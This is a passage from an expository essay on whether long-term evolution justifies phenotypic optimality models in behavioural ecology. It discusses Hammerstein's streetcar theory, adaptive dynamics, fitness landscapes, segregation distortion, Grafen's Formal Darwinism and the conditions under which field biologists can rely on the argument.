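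These mosquitoes are probably not typical. Their populations are large, the insecticide kills most susceptible larvae, and scientists monitor the mosquitoes closely because they spread disease. Milesi and colleagues noted in 2017 that the few recent duplications of this type all involve the targets of insecticides. Biologists have much less evidence about how often a repairing mutant appears where selection is weaker.

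### Mutants that overshoot, and haemoglobin C

Mutation can create new temporary stops as well as end old ones. Sellis and colleagues argued in 2011 that adaptation in diploids itself creates heterozygote advantage. A new allele must first spread in single copy, and one whose effect is the right size in single copy may have too large an effect in double copy.

Suppose that an animal's body size is 10 units below the optimum, that fitness depends only on the distance from the optimum, and that each copy of a new allele adds 8 units. Carriers of one copy are 2 units too small, so the allele spreads. Carriers of two copies are 6 units too large, so heterozygotes are the fittest and the population stops with both alleles present. In general, if the population is a distance d below the optimum and each copy adds a, the allele invades when a is less than 2d. Heterozygotes are the fittest when a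 is between two thirds of d and 2d, which is two thirds of the range of effect sizes that let an allele invade. Mutations smaller than two thirds of d avoid the problem. A population that reaches its optimum by large steps will stop along the way with both alleles present, as with the sickle-cell allele, even though none of its alleles has a side effect on another trait.

Milesi and colleagues (2017) similarly think that heterozygote advantage is common but short-lived. They suggest that few clear cases persist in nature because a change in the environment may remove the advantage, or a duplication may fix it in the whole population.

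Haemoglobin C has the opposite problem from the size allele, since it is most beneficial in double copy and slightly harmful in single copy. Even in a population without the sickle-cell allele, selection works against C until its frequency passes 1.8%, but drift can carry it past that threshold if the population is small. Under the standard formula for drift and selection, a single new copy of C in a population of 1,000 has about a 0.8% chance of fixing, sixteen times the chance of a neutral mutation. In a population of 100,000 the chance is practically zero. Large populations produce more mutants, but for an allele like C, each mutant's chance of fixing falls so steeply with population size that the extra mutants do not compensate.

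The result depends on a difference of 0.006 between the estimated fitnesses of AA and AC individuals. If AC individuals were slightly fitter than AA, C would invade a population of any size that lacked S, but it would still have to compete with S where S is common. All the figures assume that malaria is present, and C would lose much of its advantage if malaria disappeared before C had spread.

### *E. coli* in the flask

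Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* removes several of these obstacles. More than thirty years ago, his laboratory started twelve populations in flasks, and each day researchers move 1% of each to fresh medium. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so genetic reshuffling does not break up successful genotypes. The medium stays the same, and the populations are large enough for many useful mutations to spread at once.

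Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, reports that the experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic interrupted it, and that the results support the view that fitness is still improving. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take 1.8 million years. Lynch adds that the gains have become smaller over time. The populations therefore seem to be approaching a state in which no mutant can do better, but they have not reached it.

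Published figures for the total fitness gain differ. Lynch gives an average of 30% over 60,000 generations in three of the populations, whereas Kokko discusses a widely repeated figure of 70% by generation 20,000. The way researchers measure fitness may account for some of the gap. They thaw the ancestor, grow it in the same flask as its descendants and compare how fast the two multiply. Kokko objects to the usual practice of dividing one growth rate by the other, because the ratio is meaningless if the ancestor's growth rate is zero. She also corrects the common belief that evolved bacteria grow 70% faster on their own. When grown separately, they produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

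Kokko's explanation is that an advantage over a competitor disappears once the competitor is gone. In a population of fixed size, a strain that leaves 1.7 descendants for every one its rival leaves will take over, and then each of its cells will again leave one descendant on average. An organism's environment includes the other members of its species, so it changes whenever a better type spreads.

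The bacteria may have changed their own conditions in another way. In one of the populations that Lynch describes, two groups of clones coexisted at lasting frequencies, possibly because each releases a substance that the other can use. If so, selection could change even though the medium did not, but a theory that allows for frequency dependence can still describe the outcome.

One of the twelve populations also evolved the ability to use a new food source. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* does not normally use when oxygen is present. A mutation in the control region of a gene let some cells take up citrate weakly. While this mutation was still rare and perhaps neutral, a second mutation at another locus in the same lineage made uptake much stronger and carried both to fixation. The large gain required both mutations in one line of descent. The other eleven populations never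 acquired the ability in more than 40,000 generations of the same daily routine.

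## Existence and reachability of the final state

Lenski's bacteria are still improving after more than 70,000 generations in the same medium. Biologists can use the streetcar theory to work out what a population must look like at its final stop, but some populations may have no final stop, and others may never reach theirs. Weissing raised both problems in the 1996 article in which he extended Hammerstein's two results. He noted that many interesting systems have no long-term stable state, and he thought it unclear whether a series of gene substitutions would lead to such a state where one exists. He also doubted that game theory could ever characterise stability in populations with several phenotypes.

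### Resisting mutants and attracting populations

Theorists approach these problems through invasion fitness. A mutant can spread only if its invasion fitness, written as a growth factor w/W, exceeds 1. *Theoretical Approaches in Evolutionary Ecology* (Lion 2017) uses a growth rate instead, which has to exceed 0. Let x be the trait of everyone in the population and y the trait of a mutant. The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness with respect to y at y = x. Mutants with slightly larger traits invade if the gradient is positive, and mutants with slightly smaller traits invade if it is negative. A population can only come to rest where the gradient is zero.

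Suppose that the invasion fitness is

2x(y − x) − (y − x)².

In a population at 0, a mutant with trait value y has invasion fitness −y², so every mutant declines and 0 is an ESS. In a population at 0.1, however, a mutant at 0.12 has invasion fitness 0.0036 and spreads, while a mutant at 0.08 has −0.0044 and dies out, so the population moves away from 0. Larger mutations do not bring it back to 0, because only mutants between 0.1 and 0.3 can invade a population at 0.1. Even a mutant at exactly 0 has invasion fitness −0.03 and dies out.

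This formula could describe animals that work together, where an effort of y lowers an animal's fitness by y² and raises it by 4xy when the others make an effort of x. An animal that works alone gets no benefit, so no harder worker can invade a population of idlers. But if everyone already makes a small effort, an animal does better by making a slightly larger one. The formula can only hold for small efforts, since otherwise effort would increase without limit.

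For a state to be convergence stable, so that small mutations bring nearby populations towards it, the selection gradient must be positive just below it and negative just above it. In the example the gradient is 2x, which has the opposite signs. Reversing both signs in the formula gives

−2x(y − x) + (y − x)².

Now the gradient is −2x, and populations approach 0 from either side. Once they arrive, the invasion fitness of a mutant is y², so every mutant can invade, whichever side of 0 it is on. The signs of the two terms can combine in four ways:

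| Invasion fitness | 0 resists mutants | Nearby populations approach 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2x(y − x) − (y − x)² | yes | yes | The population settles at 0 |
| 2x(y − x) − (y − x)² | yes | no | Only a population already at 0 stays there |
| −2x(y − x) + (y − x)² | no | yes | The population approaches 0, then splits |
| 2x(y − x) + (y − x)² | no | no | The population leaves 0 |

*Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) traces the discovery that a state can have one of these properties without the other to Eshel and Motro (1981) and Eshel (1983). This happens only under frequency dependence. If evolution always increases some fixed quantity, small steps lead to a local maximum of that quantity, which also resists small mutations. The Hawk–Dove game is frequency-dependent, but its ESS can still be reached because selection pushes the population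 towards it from both sides.

A biologist can check convergence stability from payoffs alone, just like the ESS condition, at least while the population has a single phenotype.

### When a population splits in two

A population described by the third row of the table does not remain at 0. Types on opposite sides of 0 can each invade the other, so neither replaces the other. Suppose half the animals are at −0.1 and half at 0.1, and a mutant's fitness depends on the average trait of the animals it meets. A mutant at 0.12 then has an invasion fitness of 0.12² − 0.1² = 0.0044, while a mutant at 0.08 has −0.0036. The two types therefore evolve apart, a process called evolutionary branching.

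In Lion's model, asexual types compete for a range of resources. The population starts with a bell-shaped distribution of traits around 0.5. The average rises to about 1.1, where selection begins to favour both extremes. The distribution then splits into two clusters while the average hardly changes.

Sexual reproduction complicates this, because parents of different types have intermediate offspring. *The Long-Term Evolution of Multilocus Traits Under Frequency-Dependent Disruptive Selection* (van Doorn and Dieckmann, 2006) contrasts models with very many loci of tiny effect, which predicted an ever broader bell curve of trait values, with models of asexual reproduction, which predicted separate types. The paper simulates a sexual population with several loci and a continuing supply of new alleles.

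In the model, newborns scatter at random over two habitats. The best trait value is 1.5 in one habitat and −1.5 in the other, and an animal whose trait is a distance d from the local optimum survives with probability e^(−d²/2). A specialist always survives in its own habitat but has a 1% chance in the other. A generalist at 0 has a 32% chance in either. Each habitat supplies half of the breeding adults, however many survive there, so specialists do well when they are rare. The adults then mate at random.

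A population far from 0 evolves towards it. If a rare mutant with a trait of 0.5 then appears among generalists, it survives 1.87 times as well as a generalist in the first habitat and 0.42 times as well in the second. The average is 1.14, so the mutant spreads. If the optima were at 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the average would be 0.91, and the population would stay at 0. In general, small mutations don't spread among generalists when the distance from 0 to each optimum is less than the width of the survival curve, which is 1 here.

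The main simulation had 1,000 animals and three loci with additive effects. Each allele mutated with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per generation, and a typical mutation changed the trait by about 0.03.

| Generations | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | The population evolved to the generalist trait, with little variation |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | All three loci became variable, producing seven phenotypes |
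| 30,000 to 125,000 | Variation grew at one locus and disappeared at the others |
| After 125,000 | The two kinds of allele at the last variable locus became unequal in effect and frequency |

Only one locus stays variable because random mating then produces fewer intermediate animals. If three loci contribute equally to the difference between the extremes, only 1 newborn in 32 has an extreme phenotype, compared with half if one locus accounts for all of it. In the one-locus case, the other half are heterozygotes, which suit neither habitat. The last phase further reduces the share of poorly adapted newborns. One homozygote comes to match the first habitat and the heterozygote the second, and the allele this homozygote lacks settles at a frequency of about a quarter.

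| Genotype | AA | Aa | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Share of newborns | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Fitness relative to the average | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

The fitnesses in the last row follow from the survival rule. By Hammerstein's criterion, this population has not reached a final stop, because its phenotypes are not equally fit. An allele that gave all its carriers a trait value of −1.5 would grow by about 32% per generation, but no such allele can arise as long as allele effects are additive.

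Van Doorn and Dieckmann also ran a version in which dominance could evolve. One locus again remained variable, and by generation 700,000 the poorly adapted homozygote had the same phenotype as the heterozygote. All newborns then matched one habitat or the other. The streetcar theory would predict this outcome, since the wider range of mutations removed the last genetic constraint.

The result held in simulations with up to 250 loci. Close linkage delayed this outcome, and in one calculation with two tightly linked loci, the second locus stayed variable for 1.5 million generations. Larger and rarer mutations blurred the phases but led to the same outcome on average. With more than two habitats, more loci could stay variable, but always fewer than the number of habitats.

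In this class of models, long-term evolution simplifies the genetics of a polymorphic population, although Weissing saw little prospect of a general rule. The result depends on alleles whose effects can grow without limit through many small mutations. Van Doorn and Dieckmann note that models with a fixed set of alleles of limited effect can maintain variation at several loci. Reaching the final state also takes so long that a biologist studying a real population might well find it in an earlier phase.

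Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, is more pessimistic. She argues that the way genotypes map onto phenotypes can qualitatively change the course of evolution in ways that a phenotypic model cannot predict or explain, and that this is a reason to distrust the model's predictions even in the long term. Van Doorn and Dieckmann's additive model gives a mild example, since a phenotypic model with two specialists would not predict the 6% of newborns at −4.5. A defender of phenotypic models would reply that these newborns disappear once dominance can evolve, so the disagreement is partly about which mutations to expect.

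### Populations that never come to rest

The side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, has three kinds of male. Some defend territories, some guard their mates, and some sneak matings with other males' females. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe how each kind does well when another is common. Territorial males outcompete mate-guarders, mate-guarders outcompete sneakers, and sneakers outcompete territorial males. As in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats both of the others.

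Whether such a game has an ESS depends on the payoffs. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −2 and a draw 0. No pure strategy is stable, since Paper invades Rock, Scissors invades Paper, and Rock invades Scissors. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each strategy a third of the time. In a population that does this, everyone earns −1/3, and so does a mutant that always plays Rock. But if 10% of the population are such mutants, they earn −0.30 and the others earn −0.33, because Rock earns 0 against itself while the mixed strategy averages −1/3 against Rock. The mutants keep spreading, and Paper then does well. The equilibrium is not an ESS, so no population with a single phenotype can be at a final stop.

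If a win were worth 2 and a loss only −1, the mixed strategy would earn 1/3 against Rock, while Rock would still earn 0 against itself, and the mix would be an ESS. The circular pattern alone therefore does not imply endless cycling. The three strategies coexist in the lizards, which is compatible with either case.

A population can also stay for a long time at a state that is not an ESS, even when the game has one. Suppose a third type, the Retaliator, joins the Hawk–Dove game. It behaves like a Dove until its opponent attacks, and then fights like a Hawk. With the earlier payoffs, Doves and Retaliators earn 1 against each other and against their own type. A Hawk earns less than 1 if more than a third of the population are Retaliators, so it cannot invade. But selection does not maintain any particular proportion of Doves and Retaliators. Chance can change the proportion, and each Hawk that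 appears by mutation harms Retaliators more than Doves, because Doves run away. Once Retaliators fall below a third, Hawks spread and the population moves towards half Hawks and half Doves. Retaliators cannot invade that mixture, because they would earn 0 while the others earn 0.5.

Even ordinary quantitative traits may never settle when several evolve together. Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon, in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, simulated a single species in which all individuals have the same birth rate and an individual's death rate depends on competition from the others. The population's traits cycled when there were two of them and changed chaotically when there were three. The external environment was constant in both cases, but the traits kept changing because each shift altered the competition that every individual faced.

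Doebeli and colleagues conclude that evolution should not generally be expected to increase any fixed measure of fitness. If it did, the measure would rise until it could rise no further, and the population could not cycle because returning to an earlier state would require the measure to fall. They think that complicated evolution should be the norm when many traits matter. Their simulations show that it can happen, but not how common it is in nature, because the researchers chose the competition functions. Dieckmann and Ferrière note that models in which evolution maximises something are mathematically exceptional, and that biologists may have favoured them because they are convenient.

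These examples do not contradict Hammerstein's results, which concern only which populations can be at a final stop. In rock-paper-scissors, each new type spreads because it does better than those already present, so payoffs still predict the order of invasions. But biologists can no longer assume that the phenotype they observe today is the end point of evolution. Lion notes that under selection, mean fitness can even fall until a population becomes extinct.

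### Local peaks

When fitness does not depend on frequency, a final state exists, but a population may stop at a local peak instead of the fittest genotype. A local peak is a genotype that is fitter than every genotype one mutation away. Suppose a trait depends on n DNA sites, each with two variants, and every genotype has a random fitness. Each genotype has n neighbours one mutation away, so its chance of being a local peak is 1/(n + 1). With 10 sites there are 1,024 genotypes and about 93 local peaks, and with 20 sites there are about 50,000 peaks. Real fitnesses are less random because similar genotypes tend to have similar phenotypes, so real landscapes are smoother and have fewer peaks.

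*Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (2021) similarly argues that a population with rare mutations will probably finish at a local maximum. It bases this on mathematical results about other random landscapes, in which the number of peaks also grows exponentially, but notes that these results apply only to particular models.

*Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* gives a more favourable example, a model of drug resistance in which fitness depends on the drug concentration. At concentrations where some mutants are fitter than the original type, a population starting from the original type can reach every peak by steps that each raise fitness. It may still end up on a peak other than the highest. With 10 mutations, the population always reached the highest peak at very low and very high concentrations, where there is only one peak, but not always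 in between.

Defenders of the streetcar theory can accept local peaks. Weissing describes the states that satisfy the first result as local optima, and a behavioural ecologist who compares a phenotype with similar alternatives is also testing for a local optimum. A peak among genotypes also need not be a peak among phenotypes, because an allele at another locus may produce the better phenotype directly and allow the population to leave the peak. This reply is stronger for a trait that many loci can alter, such as the share of sons in a brood, than for a complex organ that requires particular combinations of changes.

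### Kaznatcheev's argument from computational complexity

Biologists usually assume that a population quickly reaches a local fitness peak, even if not the highest one. Artem Kaznatcheev challenged this assumption in *Genetics* in 2019. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, his claim concerns landscapes whose structure turns the mountain into a maze.

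A small example shows how a climb can be much longer than the distance to the top. Suppose that a genotype has three sites, each either 0 or 1, with these fitnesses:

| Genotype | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 010, 100 and 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

The best genotype, 110, is two mutations away from 000. But each direct route passes through a genotype with fitness 0.90, so a population that improves by one mutation at a time has to take four steps. It first changes the third site from 0 to 1 and later changes it back. The landscape has only one peak, and every step increases fitness. With eight sites, a route of this kind can take 98 steps, although no two genotypes are more than eight mutations apart. With 20 sites, it can take more than 300,000.

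Computer scientists distinguish problems that take polynomial time from those that take exponential time. A search over n sites that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps for 100 sites, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Kaznatcheev calls a landscape easy if a population can find a local peak in a feasible number of steps and hard if it cannot. He showed that some landscapes with only one peak are hard for a population that fixes one beneficial mutation at a time. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly, even with recombination or a different population structure.

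The second claim relies on an unproven conjecture in computer science, which most experts believe, that no fast method exists for a certain large family of search problems. The argument also assumes a finite landscape that does not change. This makes the claim more surprising, because a population could keep improving for billions of years in a constant environment. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) adopts the distinction and proposes a common mathematical form for easy and hard landscapes.

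If Kaznatcheev is right about natural landscapes, the streetcar has a final stop but does not reach it. The population would not even make a long temporary stop, because a better mutant would always be nearby. On a hard landscape, the advantage of the best available mutants also cannot shrink too quickly, and he links this to the slowing but continuing gains in Lenski's bacteria. Those gains do not settle the matter, because improvement on an easy landscape with many sites of small effect could slow in much the same way, particularly when useful mutations compete.

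The theorems show that hard landscapes exist, and Kaznatcheev regards their frequency in nature as an open empirical question. Hardness also describes the worst case, so a typical population on such a landscape might do better. For a simple behaviour, the phenotypic gambit requires much less than solving a difficult search problem. A population can adjust one quantity, such as how often its members play Hawk, through many small mutations in the same direction. A population that never reaches the exact peak may still come close enough for its phenotype to match an optimality model.

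In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues study the related question of how long a population takes to find a DNA sequence with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection leads towards the target over a broad region. The search takes only polynomial time if some process, perhaps repeated copying of an existing gene, keeps producing fresh starting sequences a few mutations from the target. Evolution can therefore find some otherwise hard targets by starting close to them, but it is not guaranteed to find any particular one.

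### Genes that bias their own transmission

The proof of Hammerstein's first result assumes fair inheritance. Geneticists call departures from it segregation distortion. *Molecular and chromosomal studies on the origin of t-haplotypes in mice* (Hammer, 1991) reviews the best-known case in mammals. A t haplotype is a variant form of about a third of mouse chromosome 17, and males with one copy pass it to more than half of their offspring. Parts of it are inverted relative to the normal chromosome, which prevents recombination from breaking it up.

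Suppose that males with one copy pass it to 90% of their offspring, that females pass it to half, and that embryos with two copies die, as they do with many t haplotypes. If k is the proportion of a carrier male's sperm that contain it, the share of adults with one copy settles at

1 − √((1 − k)/k).

With k = 0.9, two thirds of adults carry the haplotype and a fifth of embryos die. With fair inheritance, k = 0.5, no adults carry it. The haplotype gives the mice no benefit in this model and persists only because it gets into more than half of a carrier male's sperm. Wild mice carry t haplotypes less often than simple models of this kind predict, so other forces probably act against them.

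This equilibrium is not the organism's optimum, and a mutation elsewhere in the genome may disrupt it. An allele on another chromosome could restore fair inheritance in carrier males. At the equilibrium, a third of eggs contain the haplotype, so a carrier male normally loses 30% of his embryos, but only 17% if he has the new allele. The allele gets into half of his sperm in either case, so the extra survivors help it spread. As inheritance becomes fair again, selection removes the haplotype. Selection favors the opposite effect in alleles within the haplotype, but they are a small part of the genome.

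If suppressors can arise, a defender of the streetcar theory can therefore treat segregation distortion as one more temporary stop. But new distorters can also arise, and existing suppressors may not block them. If this keeps happening, neither the genes nor the mice's survival will settle permanently, even if the best phenotype stays the same.

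## How far the theory justifies ignoring genetics

Hammerstein's results describe the population states that could last in the long run. A behavioural ecologist usually wants something narrower, such as a prediction of how long the males of one species of fly guard their mates, made without studying the flies' genes. To get from the results to the prediction, the biologist has to argue roughly as follows:

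1. Only a population at a phenotypic optimum, or at a Nash equilibrium where fitness depends on frequency, can resist every mutant that arises in the long run.
2. Guarding time has such a state, and fly populations evolve towards it.
3. Mutation has supplied the alleles they needed, and the costs and benefits of guarding have stayed the same for long enough, so the flies have arrived.
4. The biologist's model covers the guarding times that mutation can produce and gives each one the right fitness.
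5. The flies therefore guard for about as long as the model predicts, whatever their genes.

The streetcar theory establishes only the first step, and only if mutation can produce suitable alleles. It shows that a population has the best phenotype if it can resist every mutant, but not whether any particular population can do so. In *Genetic versus phenotypic models of selection*, Weissing carefully wrote that the theory of long-term evolution "postulates" that genetic constraints disappear in the long run.

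To list the phenotypes available in the model, a biologist needs some knowledge of which mutations occur, as well as ordinary fieldwork. Among the mosquitoes near Montpellier, RS individuals combined some resistance with a moderate fitness cost well before 1993, so a biologist might have listed that phenotype as available. Yet no common allele produced it in every carrier until the duplications spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of optimality models usually treat such limits on the available phenotypes as background to the model, whereas Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould treated them as rival explanations of the trait.

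### Four claims about maximising fitness

Birch's four claims, which he labels MAX-A to MAX-D, help to locate the gap between the first step and the conclusion:

| | Where the population comes to rest | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a stable equilibrium is a maximum of mean fitness | MAX-B: selection moves the population towards higher mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: at a stable equilibrium, every individual has the best available phenotype | MAX-D: selection moves the population towards a state in which every individual has it |

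Moran's phenomenon is a counterexample to both claims about mean fitness. In a longer companion paper, *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch asks whether a stricter definition of stability could rescue MAX-A. The usual definition, that a population returns after a small disturbance, does not help, because populations also return to branching points, where fitness is at a minimum. Requiring resistance to mutants rules out branching points, but it leads to Nash equilibria, where mean fitness need not be at a maximum either.

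The streetcar theory supports MAX-C if MAX-C is read as a claim about the final stop. Birch reconciles MAX-A and MAX-C, which contradict each other at the sickle-cell equilibrium, by assigning them to different timescales. Claims about mean fitness usually concern short-term changes in allele frequencies. Claims about individual fitness concern "mesoevolution", Hans Metz and Peter Godfrey-Smith's term for a longer period in which populations have time to escape such equilibria.

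To predict what flies do today, a biologist also needs MAX-D, or some other reason to think that the population has reached its final stop. Hammerstein did not try to prove MAX-D, and Birch regards it as an empirical question.

Even a population that reaches a final stop may not reach the one a biologist expects. Van Cleve describes a game in which two animals earn 8 each if both use behaviour A, 4 each if both use behaviour B, and nothing if they differ. Both behaviours are ESSs. Among B players, a rare A player nearly always meets a B and earns nothing, so the population stays with B, although every animal would earn twice as much if they all used A. MAX-C is true of this population, since no animal could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

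Foster and Young proposed a way to choose between such states in 1990. Chance occasionally carries mutants past the point where selection starts to favour them. A mutants need to reach one third of the population and B mutants two thirds, so A replaces B more often than the reverse. When mutation and drift are very weak, the population spends nearly all its time at A. But the move from B to A can take an extremely long time. In a standard model of drift with a baseline fitness of 2, a single A mutant among 100 animals has about one chance in 250 million of taking over. Among 1,000 animals, the chance is below one in 10⁷⁰.

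Because the theory relies on mutation, it also changes what counts as an explanation. If two species of fly guard for different times, a behavioural ecologist will look for a difference in how guarding affects reproductive success. Under the streetcar theory, one species may simply have had a mutation that the other lacks. Similarly, an optimality model can explain why using citrate is advantageous, but not why only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved the ability.

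### Grafen's route without mutation

Grafen's Formal Darwinism project connects selection with optimality without assuming anything about future mutations. Birch at first saw the absence of mutation as a limitation, but later thought Grafen had left it out on purpose so that, unlike Hammerstein, he would not rely on it. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, examine whether the resulting proofs give behavioural ecologists what they need.

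In Grafen's framework, a biologist specifies a set of possible phenotypes and asks which has the highest fitness. Grafen proves several conditional statements, which he calls links, about how gene frequencies change. Three of the links cover the three possible situations, in which every individual has the best phenotype, all are equally fit but fall short of the best, or individuals differ in fitness. When they differ, the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with fitness, which measures how strongly fitter individuals tend to carry more copies of the gene.

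At the sickle-cell equilibrium, with the illustrative fitnesses used earlier, the average newborn has 0.4 copies of S and a fitness of 0.84. The average product of a newborn's copies of S and its fitness is 0.336, which equals 0.4 × 0.84, so the covariance between copies and fitness is zero and the frequency of S does not change. Grafen's link is correct, even though most newborns lack the best phenotype.

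Okasha and Paternotte conclude from such cases that Grafen's links hold whether or not behavioural ecologists are right to assume that development does not greatly restrict the range of phenotypes and that inheritance does not prevent the best one from taking over. The links would hold "even in a world where genetic constraints were ubiquitous", so they are no evidence that constraints are rare in ours.

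Grafen described heterozygote advantage as exceptional and expected "something close to fitness maximization" in general. Okasha and Paternotte ask what this judgement is based on, since interactions between genes are common. Grafen also distinguished links that hold substantively from links that hold trivially because their "if" clause is false. But the three situations exclude one another, so two of the three links are trivial in every population, and the distinction cannot separate the exceptional cases from the ordinary ones.

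An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that some gene must be expected to change in frequency whenever individuals differ in fitness. The sickle-cell equilibrium seems to refute this. Grafen avoided the problem by counting every conceivable gene, including those that no individual carries. For example, an allele found only in malaria-resistant people would become more common, and it counts even if no such allele exists. Okasha and Paternotte find this reading "slightly peculiar" and would count only genes actually present. Conceivable genes play the same role here as future mutants do in the streetcar theory, except that nobody claims they will ever arise.

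Grafen conceded the "element of evasion" in such cases, and Birch at first concluded that the links do not imply MAX-C. Birch later read Grafen more sympathetically and accepted his special meaning of "equilibrium", but even on that reading it remains open whether populations reliably reach such equilibria. Grafen's proofs therefore do not establish MAX-D.

### Foundation or opening bet

Some behavioural ecologists have treated the matter as settled. Birch quotes West and Burton-Chellew, who said in 2013 that their field had "an extremely solid theoretical grounding" and cited Grafen in support. Hammerstein had also wanted such a grounding in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution* (1996). Van Cleve calls the theorem on external stability a "robust mathematical justification" for ESS models, assuming that long-term evolution is a reasonable model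 of how phenotypes evolve. That assumption includes most of what the biologist studying flies would still have to establish.

Birch thinks theory alone can never guarantee that evolution ends at a fitness maximum, because some genetic systems allow this and others do not. A model may predict a trait correctly only because the trait's genetics happened to be favourable, and Birch does not count such a lucky truth as knowledge. He recommends using the gambit to generate hypotheses. It requires only information that biologists can obtain, such as how a behaviour affects fitness and how closely the animals involved are related, and it has regularly produced credible ideas. He thinks each idea should remain a hypothesis until biologists know the trait's genetics and whether those genetics are compatible with the hypothesis.

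This standard seems too strict, because a hypothesis can gain support in other ways. A correct prediction for one population may be luck, but luck is a poor explanation if the model keeps succeeding under different conditions and fails where biologists have independent reasons to expect it to fail. Hammerstein and Riechert's study of desert spiders provides some support of this kind, since the model failed where gene flow was heavy. Okasha and Paternotte likewise accept that the success of behavioural ecology may justify its assumptions, in which case the evidence comes from the field's record rather than from a theorem.

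### Putting population structure back in

Van Cleve's 2020 paper takes another approach, which is to build a model on population genetics and simplify it until a long-run prediction emerges. Suppose that everyone in a population of N haploid individuals has trait value z, and a mutant appears with the value z + δ, where δ is small. The mutant's chance of taking over is approximately

1/N + δS(z).

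The first term is the chance of an allele that makes no difference. S(z) is the selection gradient. It adds the trait's effect on its bearer's fitness to the effects of the same trait in other individuals, each weighted by the probability that they carry the same allele by descent. When the population consists of equal groups that exchange migrants, S(z) is proportional to

−c + rb,

where c is the cost to the individual, b is the benefit it receives from groupmates with the trait, and r is the relatedness of groupmates. Biologists call the condition that this expression be positive Hamilton's rule.

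Suppose an effort of z reduces a helper's fitness by z² and adds z to a groupmate's fitness, after allowing for competition within the group. The selection gradient is then proportional to r − 2z, where r is relatedness, so the population evolves to an effort of r/2. This is 0.125 when relatedness is 0.25 and zero when groupmates are unrelated. A biologist studying this behaviour can ignore which gene affects it but needs to know how far animals move before they breed, because that movement determines relatedness.

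The model assumes one haploid locus and the strict version of long-term evolution, with at most one mutant at a time. It therefore assumes the simplest version of the phenotypic gambit, since a haploid population has no heterozygotes and so cannot have the sickle-cell problem, in which the fittest genotype does not breed true. Connecting a model with many loci and many groups to the ESS remains an open problem.

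Some theorists, including Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, use a related measure called lineage fitness, which also applies to mutants with large effects. It is the number of copies that a mutant allele leaves, averaged over all the situations in which its copies occur. Suppose animals live in pairs, and a mutant helper has a fitness of 1.2 when paired with another helper and 0.95 when paired with a non-helper. If a fraction q of the helpers live with another helper, their lineage fitness is 0.95 + 0.25q, which exceeds 1 when q is above 0.2. So the mutant fails if animals pair at random, but it can succeed if relatives stay together.

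In these examples the optimum depends on how a population lives, but it can also depend on the genes themselves. Van Cleve's 2023 review describes a model in which the environment switches between two states every 50 generations and the mutation rate can evolve. If the gene that controls the mutation rate never recombines with the gene that affects survival, the stable rate is about 1 in 50. Recombination lowers this rate, and enough recombination reduces it to zero. Recombination had no influence in Hammerstein's proof because the mutant gave all its carriers the same advantage. An allele that raises the mutation rate benefits only if it stays with the useful mutations it causes, and recombination separates them.

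Genetic constraints also matter when several traits evolve together. Van Cleve notes that even with two traits, mutations that affect both can strongly influence the final state. He adds that independence from genetics was important when biologists had little genetic data, but may be less useful now, because genetic data cannot inform a theory that ignores them.

### When a field biologist can rely on the argument

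In his companion paper, Birch suggests that biologists should look for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that a particular trait met those conditions. The evidence from the preceding sections suggests six conditions for the streetcar argument. A biologist can check most of them without identifying any genes:

| Condition | What to check | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many mutations can shift the trait a little in either direction | Whether selective breeding can raise and lower it | Citrate use in *E. coli* |
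| Payoffs have stayed the same while the alleles arose and spread | Population size and the history of the habitat | Mosquitoes under changing insecticide doses |
| Few immigrants come from places with different payoffs | Movement between sites | Desert spiders beside rivers |
| The game has an ESS that small mutations approach | The payoffs | Rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses |
| The trait does not affect inheritance, and the model includes any tendency of relatives to interact | Life history and dispersal | Mutation rates in a changing environment |
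| Phenotypes that coexist are equally fit | Offspring counts for each phenotype | Sickle-cell anaemia |

The last condition is the most useful because it directly tests whether the population is at a final stop. If one phenotype does clearly better than the others but still does not take over, something is holding it back, possibly inheritance. When parents with the best phenotype keep having offspring without it, as two AS parents do, the phenotype does not breed true.

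Equal fitness is hard to establish precisely. If animals leave two young each on average, with Poisson variation, a biologist needs about 100 animals of each type for an even chance of detecting a 20% difference in fitness, and about 40,000 for a 1% difference. Fieldwork can therefore reveal a genetic constraint as severe as the sickle-cell one but will miss many smaller ones. Unequal fitness can also have causes other than genetic constraint. A small male may do worse than a large one even when each uses the best tactic for its size, so biologists should compare animals in similar condition.

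A match between the average phenotype and the optimum is weaker evidence. In the imaginary bird whose best clutch is five, half the females might lay four eggs and half six. The average would be five, but each female would raise 2.4 chicks instead of 2.5. For this reason, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober require a model to predict the trait accurately and to fit all individuals in the population equally well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they compare a model that includes only selection with one that adds drift or constraints. They accept selection as a sufficient explanation if the simpler model passes both tests and the fuller model does not. One difficulty with such comparisons, Godfrey-Smith points out, is that a more complex model usually fits the data better, partly by fitting noise.

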